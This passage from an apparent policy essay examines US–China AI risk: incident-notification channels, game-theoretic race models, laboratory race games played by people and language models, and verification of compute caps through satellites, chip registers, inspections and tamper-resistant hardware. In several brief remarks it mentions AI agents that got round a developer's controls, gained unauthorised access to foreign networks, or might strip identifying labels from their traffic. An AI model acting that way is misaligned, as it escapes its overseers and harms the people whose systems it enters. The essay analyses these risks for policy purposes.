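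The two governments would then have to agree on what triggers a notification, and experts' suggestions differ. Triolo expects a low threshold, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in the other country. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh define an incident as something that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would not meet their definition, and the one at Hugging Face probably would not either. In the Fujian example, under a high threshold, Washington would have no duty to call until the records had gone down, when a call would help least.

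A low bar for notifying the other government is therefore better, provided that most notices are routine and only a few are treated as urgent. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A low bar has a drawback that governments may not like to discuss. If an American AI agent finds a way into a Chinese network, American intelligence may want to use it, and notifying Beijing means giving it up.

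Someone also has to be on duty to receive the message. The Australian agency had a cybersecurity centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email went elsewhere. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle messages for the United States, with technical help from CAISI, and that the Foreign Ministry handle them for China, alongside the country's internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations sour. They also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the staff know each other and the line works.

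Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The victim doesn't want to describe its networks, and the sender doesn't want to reveal what its best model can do. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a short form that avoids most of these disclosures. The two sides would exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident they are about who did it, any signs of a forged trail, and the steps taken to contain it. The form would be quick to fill in, but it would leave out the company's record of what it had asked the agent to do, which is the best evidence of an accident. Beijing would have to trust the American account of those instructions, at least until a later review.

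### The hotline, the navies and the balloon

On 27 October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, an American U-2 spy plane flying to the Arctic lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters to protect it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Moscow could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. Letters between the two leaders took hours to encode, transmit and translate, and Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba read out on Moscow radio partly to save time.

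In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. The hotline used a pair of teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech, and operators tested it constantly. It proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to help it.

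Johnson knew why his aircraft were flying and needed only a fast way to tell Moscow. A hotline for AI accidents would be harder to use because the sender may not know what its own country's agents are doing. A hotline would not have helped Hugging Face between 11 and 19 July.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the two sides behaved. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another and use agreed signals, and it banned mock attacks. It also had the two navies meet every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement survived the bad relations of the early 1980s.

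In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose something similar for AI, modelled on existing US–China talks about safety at sea. The two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, decide how to notify each other of incidents, and review each incident afterwards. They could add rules of conduct, for instance that companies must block test agents from the other country's hospitals and power grids, and must label the agents' traffic so that a victim knows whom to call. The comparison with ships is imperfect because captains obey orders, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had already got round OpenAI's controls. An agent might remove its label, and an attacker could forge one.

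The most recent precedent is the least encouraging. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course, while Washington said it was a spy balloon, so the dispute was over accident or intent. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart straight after the shooting, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Karson and Koh add that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Calls on the defence ministries' line require 48 hours' notice.

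Beijing refused the call in 2023 even though it was the side that had an accident to explain. Refusing a call is an easy way to show anger, and some Chinese officials have long compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed. Beijing might still answer on a civilian channel with a narrow technical purpose, but Karson and Koh concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

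### What a channel can and cannot settle

Qi would have the channel only try to find out whether an anomaly is real, contained, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later, which seems right. In the Fujian example, a technician in Washington could tell a counterpart in Beijing within hours that American companies were checking their agents, and ask which addresses the intruder was using. If a company found a match, it could stop the agent that day. Beijing would still not know whether to believe the explanation, but with the damage stopped it would have less reason to act overnight.

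Karson and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel. That would be hard, because nobody knows at the start whether an incident is an accident or an attack, so the two sides would have to use the channel for both. A government could also abuse the channel by launching a deliberate attack and reporting it as a runaway test. If that worked once, every later report of an accident would be suspect.

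Having only two leading powers helps to a point, since they need only one line of communication and each knows whom to call. But each is also likely to blame the other for an accident, as with sabotage by a third state. If a criminal group elsewhere used a downloaded model to attack the hospital in Fujian, American officials could search every company's records and find nothing to clear Washington.

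## Testing whether either side gains by racing

Two AI powers could refrain from attacking each other and still be in danger, because each might rush its own AI into use before it was safe. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by hurrying. An analyst can test for it by asking whether each country would do better to race if its rival were pacing, meaning deliberately slowing its AI development, and whether it would do better to race if its rival were racing too.

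### A race in four boxes

Suppose a country that wins the race alone gets 100, while two countries that both pace get 50 each. A disaster costs each country 100, whoever causes it, and leaves no prize. If both race, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If only one races, it wins, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, because it has more time to be careful. The average results are as follows, with the American figure first:

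| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **United States races** | 80, −10 | 5, 5 |

A lone racer gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Its rival wins nothing but shares the risk, so it gets −10. If both race, each gets 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 80 instead of 50 if the other holds back and 5 instead of −10 if the other races. Yet when both race, each gets 5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rivalry with these payoffs fails the test.

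If the lone racer's risk rises to 30 percent, racing against a pacing rival brings only 40, which is less than the 50 from pacing. The two payoffs are equal at a risk of 25 percent. Above that point, mutual pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because a country that paces while its rival races gets −30 instead of 5.

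This is a trust problem, because each country wants to pace as long as the other does. With these numbers, Washington should pace only if it is at least 78 percent sure that Beijing will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival was pacing.

Whether either side gains by racing depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. If the danger comes mostly from hurry, a country far ahead can slow down and be fairly safe, so the temptation to race remains. If it comes mostly from the technology itself, developing it alone is nearly as risky as developing it in competition, and an agreement on pace becomes worthwhile.

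There is also a third possibility:

| Risk when one races | Risk when both race | Best reply to a pacing rival | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Race | Race |
| 30% | 30% | Pace | Race |
| 10% | 50% | Race | Pace |

The last row is the game of chicken. If both countries race, each gets −25, so a country that is sure its rival will race does better by giving way. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it cannot be stopped, for instance by announcing enormous investments. This is a poor foundation for stability, because both may commit to racing before either sees the other's commitment.

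The two countries may have different payoffs. Suppose Beijing values winning alone at only 60, because it cares more about using AI widely than about being first. It would get 44 by racing while America paces, so it would rather pace too. If Washington races, Beijing is slightly better off racing (−9) than pacing (−10), so it would race, but only because Washington did. An American official watching China build data centres would see no difference between this response and a bid for dominance.

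The example also assumes that there is a single prize to win, which is in doubt, and that the game is played only once. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint, which affects whether an agreement would last.

### Cutting corners by degrees

Real developers decide how much testing to skip, rather than making a stark choice between racing and pacing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

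A team adds 1 to its score by giving up all its precautions, so skill matters much more than recklessness when μ is large. The model also includes enmity, e, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the balance is easy to work out. Cutting precautions by a small amount raises the chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster, but this matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

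s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More enemies and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. The sums are harder when teams know more, but the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for μ = 4 and full enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, and more knowledge increases the danger in both columns. Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 3.9 and 3.6. If each knows only its own capability, both feel comfortable enough to take full precautions. If each can also see the other's, the leader knows that its rival is only 0.3 behind and could overtake it by cutting corners. The leader lowers its own precautions to 0.3 to protect its lead, and the chance of disaster becomes 70 percent.

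Secrecy helps here because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This also explains an exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

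According to Armstrong and colleagues, the case in which nobody knows even their own ability was a fair description of AI research in 2013, because nobody then knew which approach would lead to powerful AI. It fits 2026 less well, since companies can now compare their AI systems on dozens of tests. The model also leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin.

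### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that assumption for a race between two states. In their model, a lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. If one state leads by k after subtracting its precautions, its odds of winning are e^(mk) to 1, where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 65 percent of the time if m is 2 and 95 percent if m is 10.

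A more decisive race is generally more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of victory by more. But whether secrecy helps depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. Openness is riskier in a decisive race, as Armstrong and colleagues found, because two states that discover they are level both cut corners. It is safer in a less decisive race, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, whereas under secrecy a weak state may gamble and, with some luck, win. In the simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the two effects balance when m is about 6, at which point a lead equal to a fifth of the whole range of capability would win about 85 percent of the time.

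The paper illustrates the argument with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Proof that the Soviet force was small might have prevented much of that build-up. But when Sputnik showed Washington in October 1957 that Moscow was slightly ahead, the United States sped up and put its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret from 1979 and set off no race.

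These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The missile build-up was also mainly a race to make more of a known weapon. The atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending grew, and by 1944 the project was taking 0.4 percent of American GDP. The team went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried slightly that it might ignite the atmosphere.

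If AI follows that path, the race should become more dangerous as progress becomes more predictable. Openness that calms the two countries while the outcome is uncertain could alarm them near the end. This complicates Kreps's advice to move quickly through the uncertain years while each side tracks the other's progress.

Two further results bear on the United States and China. First, the risk of disaster rises if the loser's carelessness can also cause one, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less. This looks realistic for AI, since a country a few months behind will still train and release its models. Second, if one government minds a disaster less than the other, its rival also takes less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind less, which is debatable, but the result requires only that one side believes this of the other.

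A wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the line of research that includes *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In that paper's model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A large American lead would therefore be more reassuring if Beijing thought it could tolerate American success.

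### When the disaster drops out of the sum

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger danger may not make the two sides more careful, because a country that refrained from racing would still suffer any disaster the race caused.

Suppose an AI costs 10 to deploy and is equally likely to work or to cause a disaster. If it works, the country that deployed it first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. In a disaster, each country loses 100. The country that deploys first expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −10. A country that waits while its rival deploys the same AI expects −0.5 × 100 = −50. Both expect to lose, but the country that deploys first expects to lose less, so each tries to deploy first.

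With these numbers, deploying beats letting the rival deploy whenever the AI is worth more than 20, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the AI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 1,020, but the lower one would stay at 20. This is because the expected loss is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a country compares the two positions. A worse disaster would therefore only widen the range in which countries deploy an AI that they expect to regret.

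In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not attack expects to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a short version of the argument, which concludes that Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy even if you don't, which in the four-box game means considering only the column in which China races. Suppose the risk is 30 percent whether one country races or both do. If China races, the United States gains 35 by racing too, however bad the disaster would be. But if China is pacing, racing stops being worthwhile once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 67. The cancellation therefore holds only for a country that assumes its rival will race. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the model with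 one by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at RAND. In their model, players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and cooperation can hold if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

The other assumption is that hurrying does not make a disaster more likely than waiting for the rival would. Suppose, in the example, that a country skips some tests to deploy first and so runs a 60 percent risk of disaster instead of 50. The size of the disaster then matters again, because deploying first is better if the loss is below 300 and waiting is better if it is above.

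The same ten-point difference can also encourage a country to race. If a country thinks its own AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, then the worse the disaster, the stronger its reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and finds such reasoning in the public statements of company heads such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. If two governments each thought themselves the more careful, both would hurry, though at least one would be wrong.

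Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a deposit. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a disaster, which no company or state could pay if the disaster were global. Governments could also promise the loser of the race a share of the benefits, which would have to be about 45 percent in the example where a disaster causes a loss of 100. *The IAEA Solution* considers a similar bargain, in which the laggard stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. But the laggard would have to believe that the winner would still share the benefits after winning, and nobody can enforce such a promise.

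### When pausing is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states either race, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, or pause, which carries none. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing here means developing with full precautions, so one of the two still wins, but more slowly. As in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lead improves a state's odds of winning but does not guarantee victory.

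Whether pausing pays depends on the cost of a disaster compared with the value of the prize. The formulas in the paper give these break-even points, as multiples of the prize:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with luck counting for twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but the loser keeps 30% of the prize's value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
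| Unequal states: the leader | Always | 1.4 |
| Unequal states: the follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the last two rows, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. The other conditions are the same as in the first row.

In a winner-takes-all race between equal states, a mutual pause can hold once the loss from a disaster is just 1.6 times the value of the prize. Below that ratio, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust problem, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could destroy a country would put the ratio above 1.6.

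The rows for unequal states are less reassuring. If a disaster would be between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as the prize is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader can be careful because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower's best chance is to cut corners while the leader is being careful. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If American AI is clearly ahead, Washington should be easier to persuade to pause, and Beijing would need to take the danger much more seriously before it joined, so the two governments could disagree about pausing even if they agreed on how bad a disaster would be.

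The model assumes that a pause removes all risk, which biases it toward pausing. It also stops as soon as one state wins, although in reality the loser might carry on and cause the disaster itself. The decision also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and American opinion polls. None of this shows what China's leaders think, and public worry has not stopped American officials from talking about winning. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

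### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume that players work out their best reply. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

Two players run rival AI companies. In each round, both choose in secret between a safe move, which advances their company by 1 step, and an unsafe one, which advances it by 1.5 and pays more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. But the winner may lose everything. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and a third of the winner's moves were unsafe, the chance of this is 30 percent. In other versions of the game, the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent.

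Mutual safety is fragile in this game because a small lead wins the whole prize. Two players who always play safe for nine rounds tie with 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins outright, and its expected payoff is about 99 even at the highest risk.

People chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. A theoretical benchmark, which tracks how four simple strategies spread through a population, predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of maximum risk, from lowest to highest. The human players showed no such sharp drop, and the comparison planned in advance, between the two higher levels of risk, showed no clear difference. People mostly responded to each other, and were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand,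 barely predicted how they would play.

If governments behave the same way, one side's visible haste may matter more than the exact odds of a disaster. But the game leaves out the feature that worries Tan most, because only the winner can suffer the setback, and a loser who was reckless throughout keeps its earnings. The participants in such experiments are also usually students and volunteers, not governments.

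Among the language models, Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 33 percent of the time in the opening rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time, and the three Gemini models did so between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People's styles of play varied far more than any one model's. A sentence in the prompt describing the company's boss as more or less willing to take risks shifted a model's unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

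Such models may also not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues checked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could change its moves even though the game was the same. These results are better evidence about the models than about how Washington or Beijing would act.

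### Two racers or several

The four-box game suggests that restraint is easier with two countries than with more. If n countries share the 100 equally when all pace, each gets less as n grows, while a lone racer can still take everything. Mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium once a lone racer's risk passes 25 percent with two countries, but the risk has to pass 40 percent with five.

Trust is also harder to sustain with more rivals. If a country is 90 percent sure that each rival is pacing, it can be 90 percent sure that everyone is pacing when it has one rival, but only 66 percent sure when it has four. If it needed 78 percent confidence to pace, as in the earlier example, it would pace with one rival and race with four.

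The fuller models mostly give the same result. In the one by Armstrong and colleagues, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams mean a closer finish and fewer precautions, unless each team's progress is secret and skill counts for a great deal. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause, but they did not calculate this. Tan holds that the cancellation works for any number of racers, so having only two would not remove the problem. The laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter. In races among three, four and five copies of a language model, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs, and there was no matching two-player version.

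But a race between two countries can have more than two teams, because each country's companies also compete with one another. American companies can see each other's public scores and have often been only weeks apart. In a decisive race, being able to see rivals' progress is most dangerous when the racers are that close. A company that would lose customers to a domestic rival within a month has a reason to cut corners even if China is not rushing. The advantage of having only two racers therefore depends on whether each government can make its own companies slow down together.

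## Finding out what the other side is building

A country willing to slow down if its rival does still has to find out whether the rival has slowed down. In the late 1950s the United States used every means it had to watch a single rival, the Soviet Union, yet it badly misjudged the number of Soviet long-range missiles, the weapons it cared about most.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. American intelligence then had to estimate how many ICBMs Moscow would have within a few years. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how the numbers fell:

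| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Even the last range was too high. The US Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted a still higher number, 880 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1964, in a dissent to the 1960 estimate printed in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

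American analysts knew the Soviet ICBM well. They could monitor its test range and believed they had detected almost every successful launch. They had no comparable information about factories and bases, so they estimated the size of the force from what the Soviet Union could build and how many missiles it would want. No one had found a network of bases, but the analysts decided this did not prove that none existed. In April 1960 a small group of specialists concluded that the test range was the only working ICBM site, yet the official forecast barely changed that year. British analysts made more accurate estimates from much the same evidence because they started from different assumptions.

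Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not have a large force of long-range missiles. By September 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), American intelligence had good coverage of more than half the areas where bases were most likely. Analysts also knew what to look for, since the bases resembled the launch sites at the test range. At eight launchers to a base, a force of 200 launchers would have needed 25 bases, and the analysts should have seen about 12 of them. They found five confirmed or possible bases.

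Counting a large force is easier than ruling out a single hidden site. An analyst who can detect half of a country's sites would miss one secret data centre half the time.

### What shows and what stays hidden

Outsiders can see a good deal of AI development. Large data centres need a lot of power and cooling, a few companies make the chips, and anyone can test a released model. Outsiders can't see a company's algorithms or its unreleased models, and they can rarely tell what a data centre is doing, because a company can use the same one to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

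Outsiders can count much of the world's AI hardware without knowing what the best model can do, which is nearly the reverse of the position of missile analysts, who knew what the weapon could do but not how many there were. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce an AI agreement, cites Epoch's figures for the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Its project to locate large data centres, which relied on public sources, had found the buildings that house about 15 percent. Epoch could attribute 1.1 million chips to China but not to particular companies there. Intelligence services presumably know more.

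### How a compute cap wears out

Since compute is the part that shows, many proposals for limiting AI would cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. The cap loses force as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. After one year a developer can match a run at the cap with a third of the compute, and after two years with a ninth. If the need falls sixfold each year, the share after two years is a thirty-sixth. In general it is

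share of the cap needed after t years = 1 ÷ gᵗ

where g is the yearly improvement.

Because training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year, a cheater needs a smaller and less conspicuous site each year. A developer who obeys the cap can also, after two years, train a model that would have taken nine or 36 times the permitted compute at the start. To keep the permitted models from becoming more capable, the two governments would have to lower the cap just as fast, which would subject more and more ordinary users to it.

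The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips it would take to reach each cap in a year if a third of their capacity went to useful work.

| Cap (operations) | H100 chips needed | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | A very large data centre, difficult to hide |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Rows of cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
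| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | A 12-metre shipping container |

At threefold improvement a year, the compute needed drops by one row about every two years, and at sixfold, about every 15 months. A model that takes a 100,000-chip site today would fit in the container in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in under four at the faster one. Better chips would shorten the time further.

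*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest rule, under which Washington and Beijing would only have to declare training runs above a certain size. This would warn each government about the other's large runs without requiring either to stop. But the threshold would also go out of date, and some models now become more capable by using more compute when they answer a question, which no rule about training would cover.

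### The tools for checking

Satellites can pick out large data centres by their cooling equipment, and a country can use them without asking anyone. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does stands out. An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones, though there were only four. Satellites work less well when a government is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

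Electricity records are useful for finding AI data centers, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The rival's utilities hold the records, so this method works only with the rival's consent.

**A chip register** would track each new chip from the factory to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible now because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are the weak point. By their rough estimate, about a million would remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace them, and a tenth of those could exceed the loosest cap in the table within a year.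 A register would also have to cover China's own chip factories, so Chinese officials would have to let foreigners into them.

**Inspections** of known data centres could show what the chips are doing. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared training run to check the result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also slow the connections between chips, so that they could serve customers but not train large models together. The International Atomic Energy Agency already keeps some nuclear sites under constant surveillance. As a last resort, inspectors could have a data centre's power cut. But the methods that would make inspections tolerable by letting permitted work continue are unfinished, and inspectors can't check sites they don't know about.

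**Chips with built-in guarantees** would do some of the inspectors' work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an extra processor, sealed inside a tamper-resistant casing with the AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A chip that detected tampering would disable itself. The extra processor would be hard to trust because its designer could leave a secret way in. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency once did this to an encryption standard.

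Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side make its own guarantee processor and that every AI chip carry both. If the two disagreed, the chip would lock. They also propose testing a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if the cheat had altered 100. Secret training needs many altered chips, but stealing a model from a protected system might need just one. The idea was at the design stage in 2025, and Aarne and Petrie thought existing commercial security features too weak for rival states to rely on. Older chips would lack the extra processor.

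**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that sensors cannot, such as a new algorithm or the purpose of a secret project. Governments can already use them but cannot count on anyone coming forward. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq learned about much of its hidden weapons work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Someone is also more likely to speak out when more people know the secret. If each person on a project has a one-in-200 chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent with 500 people and 22 percent with 50.

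Satellites, a chip register and whistleblowers make up for each other's gaps only if the same trick doesn't defeat them all. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a project, the project would escape all three one time in eight. But a better algorithm would weaken all three at once, because it would let a cheat use fewer chips. A site with fewer chips needs less cooling for satellites to spot, fewer chips missing from the register and fewer staff who might talk.

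### How much inspection two rivals can bear

If inspectors could enter every building, a government would have no way to cheat, but governments refuse that much access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. An agreement is possible only if the inspected country can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating.

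Suppose a government gains 60 by cheating on a deal unnoticed and loses 40 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 25 to the inspecting country, which learns secrets worth 5 for every ten percentage points of detection its inspections provide. Above 50 percent, the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned, so no level of inspection works. If a better method revealed secrets worth only 3 for every ten points, any level between 60 and 83 percent would work. If satellites alone gave a 60 percent chance of detection, the two countries would need no inspectors.

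Coe and Vaynman find all three outcomes in the history of arms control. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. They could not agree on aircraft, which civilian factories could also produce. Checking a limit on them would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would show France how poorly armed Britain was.

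The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but by 1972 satellites had improved enough for them to limit missiles without inspections. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to limit this way. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At the one missile factory that inspectors could monitor, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Elsewhere, inspectors measured the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

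Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no accepted equivalent of the neutron measurement. A data centre is easy to see, but the chips inside may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces alike. Even a monthly total of chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and Daley warns that a rival could store the reports and study them later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreements easier, because it can also improve espionage.

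Keeping military work in separate data centres would make the civilian ones easier to open to inspectors. But inspectors could not enter the military ones, so a country that wanted to cheat would do it there. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a country was complying could ease the problem, but both governments would have to trust the inspector's discretion and impartiality.

Inspection also reveals more about a closed state than an open one. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites has less left to hide, which is largely true of the United States and its data centres. China conceals more about its economy and armed forces, so Beijing would probably want fewer inspections than Washington, which has fewer other sources of information about its rival.

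Deciding how much detection is enough is a political judgement. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the Americans asked for seven, and neither number was based on seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification had failed. Because they would sometimes be right, Daley wants the two countries to test the verification tools together before they negotiate limits. He is also right that detecting a forbidden training run is of little use once the developer has copied the finished model.

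### Openness and the target list

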